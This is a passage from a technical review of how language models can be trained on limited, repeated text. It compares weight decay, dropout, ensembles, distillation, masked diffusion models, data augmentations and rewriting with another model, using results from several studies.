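| 16 | 3.23 | 3.12 |

The stronger setting is slightly worse than the ordinary recipe at four epochs, overtakes it at about eight and is still improving at 16, when the ordinary recipe has begun to overfit. Eight epochs of this run take 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The paper's crossover for 250 million tokens is about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, calculated with the four-parameter law and the best model size for each setting.

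The team checked this by training the models that each fit predicted would be best. Near the crossover, the two settings reached similar perplexities, 23.38 with weight decay 0.1 and 22.93 with 1.0. At 10¹⁹ operations, the optimum with strong weight decay was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs, which reached 20.34, compared with 23.13 for the ordinary recipe's 3-billion-parameter model. On 500 million tokens, the two settings were again close at 10¹⁹ operations (18.52 and 18.75), but strong weight decay was clearly better at three times that budget, with 16.63 compared with 18.16.

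The effect of a weight decay λ depends on the learning rate η, because each update shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ. Lovelace and colleagues kept the peak learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, so even a weight decay of 1.0 shrank their parameters by 0.02% per update, compared with 0.32% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model described above. A team that copies λ without the learning rate could regularise far too much or far too little.

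### Dropout

Xue and colleagues added dropout at a rate of 0.1 to their T5-Base run of 256 epochs on 134 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 62.9%, which closed about 43% of the gap to training on new text. Dropout lowered accuracy in the run on new text from 64.5% to 63.6%. Weight decay also helps with repeated text but hurts with new text.

Other methods added little. DropPath, which skips whole layers at random, gave 63.0% when added to dropout, and label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain, gave 62.6%. Training broke down when weight decay was added, so it is unclear whether weight decay could have helped.

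Because dropout slows learning while the text is still new to the model, the team also tried training T5-Large without dropout for about the first 16 of 256 epochs, then with a dropout rate of 0.1. This model learned faster at the start and performed about as well by the end as one trained with dropout throughout.

The best dropout rate depends on model size. At 0.1, T5-XL still lost some accuracy late in training, and a search from 0.1 to 0.5 put the best rate at 0.2 or 0.3. The search was run first on a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of parameters but a third of the computation, and T5-XL's results followed nearly the same curve. Searching on the mixture-of-experts model and then training T5-XL once cost about $18,000, roughly half the price of searching on T5-XL. With the tuned rate, accuracy kept improving as models grew to 2.8 billion parameters, even with only 134 million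 tokens of training data, but it stayed well below the accuracy of training on fresh text.

Dropout also works for next-token models. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 600-million-parameter model for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, held-out loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, and scores on the two benchmarks they tracked began to fall after about 84. The table gives final accuracy averaged over six language-understanding tests.

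| Setting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, no dropout | 46.8% |
| Weight decay 0.5, no dropout | 50.0% |
| Weight decay 0.1, dropout 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

The effect of dropout depends on where it is applied. In the attention layers, a rate of 0.1 stopped the loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores. In the feed-forward layers, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 both helped, while 0.5 was too high. The study did not combine dropout with stronger weight decay. Xu and colleagues used both but did not vary the dropout rate, so it is still unclear how much dropout adds to well-tuned weight decay. Kim and colleagues did not use dropout but expected it to help further.

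### Ensembles on fixed data

With their tuned settings, Kim and colleagues got a lower loss from an ensemble of medium-sized models than from one large model. Two models of 300 million parameters each beat one of 600 million, and three beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As the number of models grew, the loss approached a limit of 3.34, and the excess above that limit shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models.

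The best settings for a member of a large ensemble differ from those for a model used alone. Doubling the epochs (to 32 at 300 million parameters) and halving the weight decay made each member worse by itself but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. The members overfit in different ways, and averaging removes much of the difference. Independent training seems to be essential, since ten models trained jointly as parts of one network beat a single model by only 0.02. A different data order or random starting point provided most of the benefit.

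The lowest estimate, 3.17, is for an ensemble of infinitely many models of infinite size, which no one can train. The team fitted one curve to ensembles of up to five models to estimate the limit for each model size as more models are added, and a second curve to those limits to estimate the results for even larger models. They then calculated how much text the ordinary recipe would need to match each result.

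| Recipe on 200M tokens | Text the ordinary recipe would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4B model, tuned weight decay | 2.09 times as much | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five 1.4B models | 3.75 times | Measured |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The 5.17-fold saving is therefore a projection, and the largest saving a trained ensemble achieved is 3.75-fold. Both correspond to between 750 million and about 1 billion tokens, within the 1.6 billion on which the team trained the ordinary recipe, so the conversion from loss to equivalent tokens is sound. The saving is large partly because the baseline kept weight decay at 0.1, and tuning a single model accounts for a factor of two. The team's fitted laws imply that the savings would stay about the same on larger corpora, but the team fitted them to data only up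 to 1.6 billion tokens.

The figure is larger in a public benchmark that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and does not limit compute. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text.

Every answer from an ensemble requires running all its members, so five models of 1.4 billion parameters need as much compute to run as one of 7 billion. Averaging the members' weights into one model would avoid this, but it gave results close to random guessing for models trained from scratch.

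### Distilling the ensemble into one model

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate existing ones, the teachers. Kim and colleagues used eight models of 300 million parameters to generate a total of 10 billion tokens without prompts. They then trained a new student of the same size on this text mixed with 16 passes over the original 200 million tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Held-out loss |
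|---|---|---|
| Best single model, tuned weight decay | 300M | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight | 2.4B | 3.32 |
| Student of the ensemble | 300M | 3.36 |
| Student of a single 300M model | 300M | 3.43 |

The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the compute at inference. A student trained from a single teacher also outperformed that teacher, but only when its training data included real text. With equal numbers of tokens, a teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44 from a mixture of real and generated text, and 4.07 from generated text alone.

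The students did best with a weight decay of 0.1, the ordinary value. They trained on the same real text 16 times, but it was mixed with so much newly generated text that they apparently no longer needed strong regularisation. This supports the view that the high weight decay values in other experiments counteract the effects of repetition.

### Do the gains reach other tests?

Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by held-out loss and only then tested the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of physical common sense and school science. On average, the best ensemble outperformed the best model trained with the ordinary recipe by about 9%. The distilled student scored 62.2%, compared with 60.7% for a single tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one comparison, benchmark scores began to worsen after about twice as many epochs as held-out loss did, a delay similar to that in other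 studies.

The team also tried the approach in continued pretraining, where an existing model trains further on a specialised corpus. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text and compared the result with one pass over the full 73 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 24.3% |
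| 4B tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4B tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73B tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

Repetition contributed only 1.3 points here, while smaller batches added 3.9 and the ensemble of eight added 4.8. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the original batch size, so it might have come out ahead with smaller batches. Stronger weight decay did not help, perhaps because the starting model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Averaging the weights of the separately trained models worked here, unlike in training from scratch, and did slightly better than the ensemble while requiring only one model to be run.

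### What happens to the epoch limits

With strong regularisation, models reach their lowest loss after many more epochs. The next table compares the best epoch counts from these searches with those given by Chai and Xiong's rule for a fixed corpus, which they derived from models trained without weight decay or dropout.

| Experiment | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs by Chai and Xiong's rule | Best epochs with tuned weight decay |
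|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 300M parameters, 200M tokens | 0.67 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, 1.4B parameters, 200M tokens | 0.14 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.4B parameters, 100M tokens | 0.07 | 1.2 | 16 |
| Xu and colleagues, 664M parameters, 400M tokens | 0.60 | 3.5 | 32 |
| Xu and colleagues, 72M parameters, 400M tokens | 5.6 | 11 | 64 |

Weight decay doesn't explain the whole difference, since the teams also used different optimisers and batch sizes. The difference within a single study is smaller. Tuning weight decay exactly doubled the best number of epochs at all four model sizes in this section's first table.

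Repeated tokens remain less useful than new ones even when the loss minimum comes later. In the FineWeb runs, stronger weight decay raised the constant k in the effective-data formula from 7.8 to 14, so four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of new text instead of 3.5, and 16 epochs count as 10.2 instead of 7.6. The formula also fits the repeated runs better, with an R² of 0.95 instead of 0.58, because strong weight decay mostly prevents the rise in loss that the formula cannot describe.

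A single pass over U tokens with the model size from the Chinchilla rule takes about 0.3 × U² operations. For corpora of 100 million to 400 million tokens, the crossovers that Lovelace and colleagues calculated put the switch in weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 at roughly 60 to 120 times that compute, and the switch from 0.5 to 1.0 at roughly 300 to 370 times. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, used about 16 times, and the 20-billion-parameter *Loop the Loopies!* model used about three times. If these ratios hold at that scale, which is a long extrapolation, neither run used enough compute relative to its text to gain from stronger weight decay.

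## Experiments that vary the repeated text or the training objective

Ordinary next-token training repeats the same prediction tasks in every epoch. A passage of 2,048 tokens provides about 2,048 of them, each with a fixed prefix and a fixed target token, so a network with enough parameters can lower its training loss by memorising the targets. Weight decay and dropout make memorisation harder. Several teams have instead changed the tasks by hiding part of the text, reversing it, splitting its words into different tokens or having another model rewrite it.

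### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. For each passage, the training procedure draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability r. To generate text, the model starts with a fully masked passage and fills it in over a series of steps.

Each time the passage is repeated, a new random draw selects different tokens to mask. Ni and colleagues point out that a passage of L tokens has 2^L masked versions but only L prefixes. For ten tokens, that is 1,024 masked versions and ten prefixes, although a model learns nearly the same thing from many of the masked versions.

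Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They trained each model on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of C4 for up to 800 epochs. Both kinds used the same architecture and the training settings of Muennighoff and colleagues. The table shows the results on 100 million tokens, with model sizes calculated from the compute.

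| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss after one epoch, Chinchilla-sized model | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Lowest held-out loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Epochs in the best run | 50 | 500 |
| Parameters in the best run | about 145M | about 415M |
| Compute of the best run, in operations | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

After one epoch, the diffusion model's loss was close to 10.82, the loss from guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary. After 500 epochs, its loss was 0.16 lower than the best autoregressive model's, which is a 15% lower perplexity, but the run used 29 times as much compute. Its loss was still falling at the highest epoch counts the team tried.

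Fitting the effective-data formula gave k = 494 for diffusion models and k = 31 for autoregressive models. With those values, 100 epochs over the same text count as about 91 epochs of new text for a diffusion model and about 31 for an autoregressive one. The autoregressive figure is an overestimate, because those runs overfit and the formula cannot describe a rising loss. The formula fit the autoregressive runs less well (R² of 0.76, against 0.98 for diffusion).

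#### Where diffusion overtakes

The crossover came later on larger corpora. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the compute at which the two kinds of model reach equal loss as

C_crit ≈ 190 · U^2.17

For 100 million tokens, this gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 11 times the compute of the best autoregressive run. A team with less compute than that should train an autoregressive model, even if it has no additional text to train on.

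The best diffusion model also did better on eight of nine language tests at 100 million tokens. The clearest differences were on SciQ, a set of school science questions (68.7% against 58.1%), and on predicting the last word of a passage (15.2% against 10.9%). Several other scores were too close to chance to mean much. Prabhudesai and colleagues then trained a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion model for 130 epochs on 500 million tokens. It beat the best autoregressive model on seven of the nine tests, although they had to stop the run before it converged.

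Ni and colleagues trained diffusion and autoregressive models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens each, counting repeats, and varied the number of unique tokens from 500 million to 96 billion. With 500 million unique tokens, the diffusion model scored about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. With 500 million to 1.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive model during training, and did so later when there was more unique text. With more than 1.5 billion, it had not overtaken by the end of training.

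With 1 billion unique tokens and 96 epochs, scores fell as autoregressive models grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters but rose as diffusion models grew. The smallest diffusion model outscored autoregressive models of every size.

Diffusion models do eventually overfit. When Ni and colleagues continued some runs to 1,000 epochs, held-out loss began to rise, sooner with larger models and later with more text. Autoregressive models show the same pattern at much lower epoch counts. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters was still improving after 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens. At that point it scored 56% on HellaSwag, compared with 41% for its autoregressive counterpart.

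#### The code model and the price of diffusion

In the largest test so far, Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the same 10 billion tokens of Python code as the 1.7-billion-parameter autoregressive model described earlier. The two models were the same size, and each trained for 1.5 trillion tokens. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but only near the end, while the learning rate was falling, on HumanEval, a similar test. Ni and colleagues suspect that the difference in timing comes from the prompts, which contained three worked examples for MBPP and none for HumanEval. The diffusion model had not converged when training stopped.

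This run does not fit the crossover formula above. For 10 billion unique tokens, the formula predicts a crossover at about 10²⁴ operations, but the code run used only about 1.5 × 10²² in total. Both results could be correct, because the formula describes held-out loss on web text and Ni and colleagues compared scores on code. Still, a formula fitted to at most 100 million tokens is a poor guide to the compute needed for a corpus 100 times larger.

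Diffusion models need more training compute than autoregressive models because they train for more steps, while each step takes about as much compute. In a small comparison in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which used the same data, number of steps and hardware for both, diffusion training took 113.0 minutes and autoregressive training took 107.9. Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs at least 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive one to reach its best performance.

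Diffusion models also need more computation to generate text. An autoregressive model stores intermediate results and processes each token once, whereas a diffusion model processes the whole passage at every step. If the diffusion model takes as many steps as the passage has tokens, it needs 16 times as many operations as the autoregressive model for 16 tokens and 4,700 times as many for 4,096. Taking fewer steps reduces the computation, and much of it can run in parallel.

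### Were the autoregressive baselines well regularised?

Prabhudesai and colleagues thought their training settings might favour autoregressive models, because other researchers had tuned the settings for such models. On repeated text, the settings seem to put autoregressive models at a disadvantage instead. The weight decay was 0.1, and the best value for 100 million to 200 million tokens is 8 to 32 times higher.

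The diffusion advantage that Xu and colleagues measured at 257 million parameters disappeared when both kinds of model had strong weight decay. The two kinds also ended with similar losses at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

The diffusion model even ended slightly behind the autoregressive model at 257 million parameters, but this gap may not be real. The diffusion loss is an upper bound on the model's true prediction error, while the autoregressive loss is exact. The team also tuned epochs, learning rate and weight decay for the autoregressive model, but carried over only the new weight decay to the diffusion model. However, they used each diffusion model's best epoch and each autoregressive model's last, which favours diffusion. Overall, there is no sign of a large advantage for either.

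Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from test scores. In the 120-epoch runs that tested weight decay and dropout, a diffusion model averaged 48.1% on the six tests, above the plain autoregressive model's 46.8% but below both of the better regularised models. But the diffusion model may have needed far longer training to reach its best, if Ni and colleagues are right about how much compute diffusion models need.

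Ni and colleagues tried dropout rates from 10% to 90% on their autoregressive models. This helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. They used a weight decay of 0.1 in the code experiment and report no runs with stronger weight decay. So for about 100 million tokens, weak regularisation explains most of the reported gap. Whether it does for 1 billion to 10 billion tokens is unknown, because neither team has compared a fully tuned autoregressive model with a diffusion model trained to its limit.

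### Which part of diffusion helps?

Unlike next-token training, diffusion training hides random tokens and predicts tokens in many different orders. Both differences could matter for repeated text. Researchers have added each to autoregressive models, with conflicting results.

Gao and colleagues fed an autoregressive model the same randomly masked passages that a diffusion model sees, but still trained it to predict the next token. It averaged 48.0% on the six tests, compared with 48.1% for the diffusion model, and its held-out loss followed nearly the same curve. By this measure, masking accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain. The model still overfitted at a masking ratio of 0.1, but not at 0.3 or 0.5.

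Ni and colleagues found a smaller benefit from masking input tokens. Masking 10% of them worked best, heavier masking made their models collapse, and even the best setting stayed well below diffusion. The results may differ because the teams set the masking rate differently. Gao and colleagues used full diffusion-style masking, which draws a new rate for every passage, so the model still sees many nearly complete passages like the ones in the tests. A model that always loses 90% of its input never sees such passages.

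Prabhudesai and colleagues found that masking did not help, and neither did dropping 25% to 75% of the attention weights, but changing the order of the text did. They trained an autoregressive model with 278 million parameters on passages in several fixed orders, starting with the normal one and adding increasingly scrambled ones. Each extra order lowered the held-out loss and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 epochs came close to that of the diffusion model.

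A model that sees a passage in 16 orders over 100 epochs sees each order about six times, which is close to the number of plain repeats that autoregressive models tolerate when they have enough text. The masking runs used a model half the size and lasted only 50 epochs, so the experiment does not clearly show that order matters more than masking.

### Augmentations inside an ordinary autoregressive model

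Chen and colleagues compared these ideas systematically. Their test model is the 150-million-parameter one whose 100-epoch run overfitted after epoch 16. They kept its architecture and changed only the training examples, then tested every version on ordinary left-to-right prediction. They tried three kinds of change:

- **Noise in the input.** Some input tokens become a mask symbol or a random other token, while the model still has to predict the original text.
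- **Reordering.** Some passages run from right to left, or move a middle section to the end so that the model fills it in after seeing both sides. A special token marks the direction.
- **A more distant target.** The model predicts a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. A special token states the distance.

| Change | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
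| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5% of tokens replaced at random | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 3.865 | 44 |
| Half the passages right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Half the passages with the middle moved to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Target up to 5 ahead, usually the next token | 3.870 | 60 |
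| Target up to 5 ahead, all distances equally likely | 4.016 | 32 |
| Right to left + target usually next | 3.841 | 44 |
| 15% replaced + target usually next | 3.995 | 44 |
| 5% replaced + right to left + target usually next | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking at the same rate. The team suggests that a wrong but possible word forces the model to use context to determine whether the word belongs, whereas a mask symbol shows where the gap is. Ordinary text also never contains mask symbols.

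Predicting a distant target helped only when the model still mostly predicted the next token, the task it was tested on. It did so about 64% of the time in the successful version and 20% in the unsuccessful one. Moving the middle of the text to the end gave a slightly lower minimum loss than the baseline, but the model overfitted just as early, and its loss was above the baseline's by epoch 40. This fits the earlier result that UL2, another objective that includes filling gaps, sped up memorisation in T5.

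Replacing 15% of the tokens and predicting distant ones each worked well alone, but together they barely beat the baseline, probably because a distant token is hard to predict from a context full of wrong words. Cutting the replacement rate to 5% and adding right-to-left passages gave the best result. After the usual final reduction in learning rate, that model reached a loss of 3.792, compared with 4.000 for the baseline, which is a 19% lower perplexity.

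The gain in ability is much less certain. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests rose from 41.0% to 42.9%, but four-fifths of the increase came from COPA, a test of cause and effect on which the baseline was at chance. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 56.0% to 53.2%. The model with the best average, 43.3%, used only the distant target.

#### How much is left after weight decay?

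The baseline in these experiments had very little regularisation. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033 and a peak learning rate of 0.0006, so each update shrank the parameters by about 0.002%. Kim and colleagues' tuned recipe for a model of the same size shrinks them by 0.24%, 120 times as much. Tuning weight decay lowered the loss of Kim and colleagues' models by roughly 0.28, more than the 0.21 that the best combination of augmentations achieved here. The augmentations may therefore have much the same effect as weight decay, in which case using both would lower the loss by less than the sum of the two gains.

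Xu and colleagues tested this for masking. Their method, masked-input regularisation, adds a second term to the training loss of an already well-regularised model:

total loss = loss on the clean passage + λ · loss on a randomly masked copy

Both terms measure next-token prediction, and λ sets the weight of the second. The method lowered held-out loss at every model size and with every random seed, but only by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion (from 3.347 to 3.317). On code the reduction was 0.008 to 0.020.

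These gains are small compared with those from weight decay, but text is scarce in this setting, and the team estimates that the method is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text at 200 million to 400 million tokens. The method requires a second pass through the network for every batch. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also improved on six of eight test scores, including a 10.2-point rise on BoolQ.

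The benefit came from small improvements on many tokens. The model trained with masking had a loss at least 1 lower than the baseline on 6.6% of held-out tokens and at least 1 higher on 5.4%. The tokens that improved most were often common words or punctuation after a confusing context, such as rare names, mixed scripts or broken web text. This fits the explanation that Xu and colleagues derive from a simplified model, in which a model trained without masking relies on details specific to one passage and masking makes those details unreliable. Their theory also correctly predicts that larger models benefit more.

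### Masking only the predictable tokens

Wang and colleagues found in their mathematics runs that repetition mainly harms the predictions a model was least sure of. They concluded that random masking wastes effort because it also hides the informative words the model needs to learn from.

EntroDrop masks only predictable tokens. Before training, it uses the base model to compute the entropy of the prediction at each position, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Only the half of the tokens with the lowest entropy can be masked. The masking rate starts near zero, so that masking does not slow early learning, and rises at about the point where ordinary training would begin to overfit. The method leaves the general text in the mixture unchanged.

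Wang and colleagues tested EntroDrop in continued pretraining. A corpus of 20 million tokens from one subject made up 60% of the training text. The model with 600 million parameters made about 90 passes over this corpus, and the larger models made about 30. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.5% | 54.1% | 50.6% |
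| Weight decay | 44.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Dropout | 45.0% | 54.1% | 51.4% |
| Random masking | 44.8% | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| Masking predictable tokens | 45.5% | 55.0% | 51.8% |

EntroDrop scored highest for every model, but it beat ordinary training by only about 1 point, and at the largest size it beat weight decay by only 0.2 points. The team chose each method's checkpoint by its score on these same tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On code, EntroDrop scored 33.0% and plain random masking scored 32.9%, both well above ordinary training at 29.0%.

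The best evidence that choosing which tokens to mask helps is a direct comparison on the smallest model. Masking the predictable half gave 45.3%, while masking the unpredictable half and masking at random both gave 44.8%. The half-point difference is in the expected direction but too small to prove the explanation.

The strength of the masking affected held-out loss and accuracy differently. With no masking, held-out loss reached its minimum of 0.704 at epoch 25, and accuracy was 44.3%. With a maximum masking rate of 0.1, the minimum was 0.689 at epoch 50, and accuracy rose to 44.9%. With a rate of 0.4, loss kept falling beyond epoch 125, to 0.670, but accuracy dropped to 42.7%. Choosing the masking rate by held-out loss would therefore have selected the worst model for mathematics. The usual mismatch is the reverse, with accuracy holding up while loss gets worse.

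### Splitting the same words differently

Another method changes how the text is split into tokens but keeps the words the same. Most tokenizers start from single characters or bytes and merge frequent pairs in a fixed order, so "lowest" might always become "low" and "est". BPE dropout skips some of the merges at random, so the same word may appear as "lo", "w" and "est" in another epoch. The model can therefore be trained to predict different token sequences for the same text.

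Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on Common Crawl text for 1 to 16 epochs, skipping 5% of the tokenizer's merges, and tested them with the normal tokenization. The effect of skipping merges depended on how many times the text was repeated.

| Epochs | Change in held-out loss from re-tokenising, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

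With few epochs, the unusual splits take training away from the tokenisation that the model will face later. At 16 epochs, the benefit of re-tokenising is larger than most effects in this section, but 16 epochs is still not a good choice. Between 4 and 16 epochs, loss rose by 0.218 without re-tokenising and by 0.054 with it. The re-tokenised 16-epoch model was about 0.064 worse than a model trained normally for four epochs, which used a quarter of the compute.

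Switching the method off for the last 20% of training improved the short runs by 0.015 but made the 16-epoch run worse by 0.038. Skipping merges also produces more tokens for the same text, which increases compute. These models had no weight decay or dropout, so part of the gain at 16 epochs may come from the method providing regularisation that was otherwise missing.

### Rewriting text with another model

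With masking, reordering or re-tokenising, the model still predicts the original document's words, whereas rewriting changes those words. The experiments with invented biographies showed that such changes can determine whether a model is able to use a fact.

In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced rewriting as a way to extend a pretraining corpus. They had an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters restate documents from C4 in several styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers, and then trained smaller models on a mixture of original and rewritten text. The mixture sped up pretraining about threefold. For the same amount of training, it lowered perplexity by more than 10% on average across the parts of the Pile and raised accuracy on question-answering tests by more than 2%.

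Rewriting text with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token written, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for a forward pass. That is more than twice as many as it takes to train a 1-billion-parameter model on the same token. However, a developer only has to rewrite the text once and can then use it to train many models.

The *Kimi K2* report (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, directly compares rewriting text with repeating it. The team continued training an early version of its model on Wikipedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

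| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 each | 28.9% |

Training on ten different versions beat training on ten copies of the original by about 5 points, but 70% of that gain also appeared in the second row, where the model was trained on a single rewritten version ten times. That text was no more varied than the original, so something other than varied wording must have produced that part of the gain. The rewritten style may have been closer to the form of the questions, or the rewriting model may have added information.

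#### New wording or new information

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932". A rewriting model could change only the wording, as in "The bridge has been in use since 1932". It could also write "The bridge replaced a ferry in 1932", which adds a claim from its own training that may be true or false. A student model trained on the second rewrite learns a claim it could not have learned from the original page, however many times that page was repeated.

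A rewriting model has usually trained on trillions of tokens, and the text it produces carries some of that knowledge. If training on a small corpus plus its rewritten versions beats ten epochs on the corpus alone, the result therefore does not show that the corpus itself contained enough to learn from. A fair fresh-data baseline would also have to count the rewriting model's training text. The source of the knowledge may not matter to a developer who only wants the best model, but it matters a great deal to a team whose corpus is in a language or subject that no existing model knows well, because the rewriting model has little to add and may make mistakes.

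Two experiments described earlier come closer to isolating the effect of varied wording, because the text came from models with no outside knowledge to add. Sheikh's fine-tuning experiment avoided the later damage caused by repeated solutions by writing a new solution for each pass. In Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment, a student outperformed its single teacher, although both had trained on the same 200 million tokens, so the gain came from presenting what the teacher had learned in a more varied form. Varied wording does not guarantee transfer, though, as the Hubble model trained on paraphrased test questions showed.

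Ni and colleagues object that rewriting needs an elaborate pipeline designed by experts and is not guaranteed to improve all abilities evenly, whereas a diffusion model gets its variety from random masking alone. Rewriting does take more effort, but masking can only hide words already in the text, so it cannot give a model a second way of stating a fact that appears in one document.
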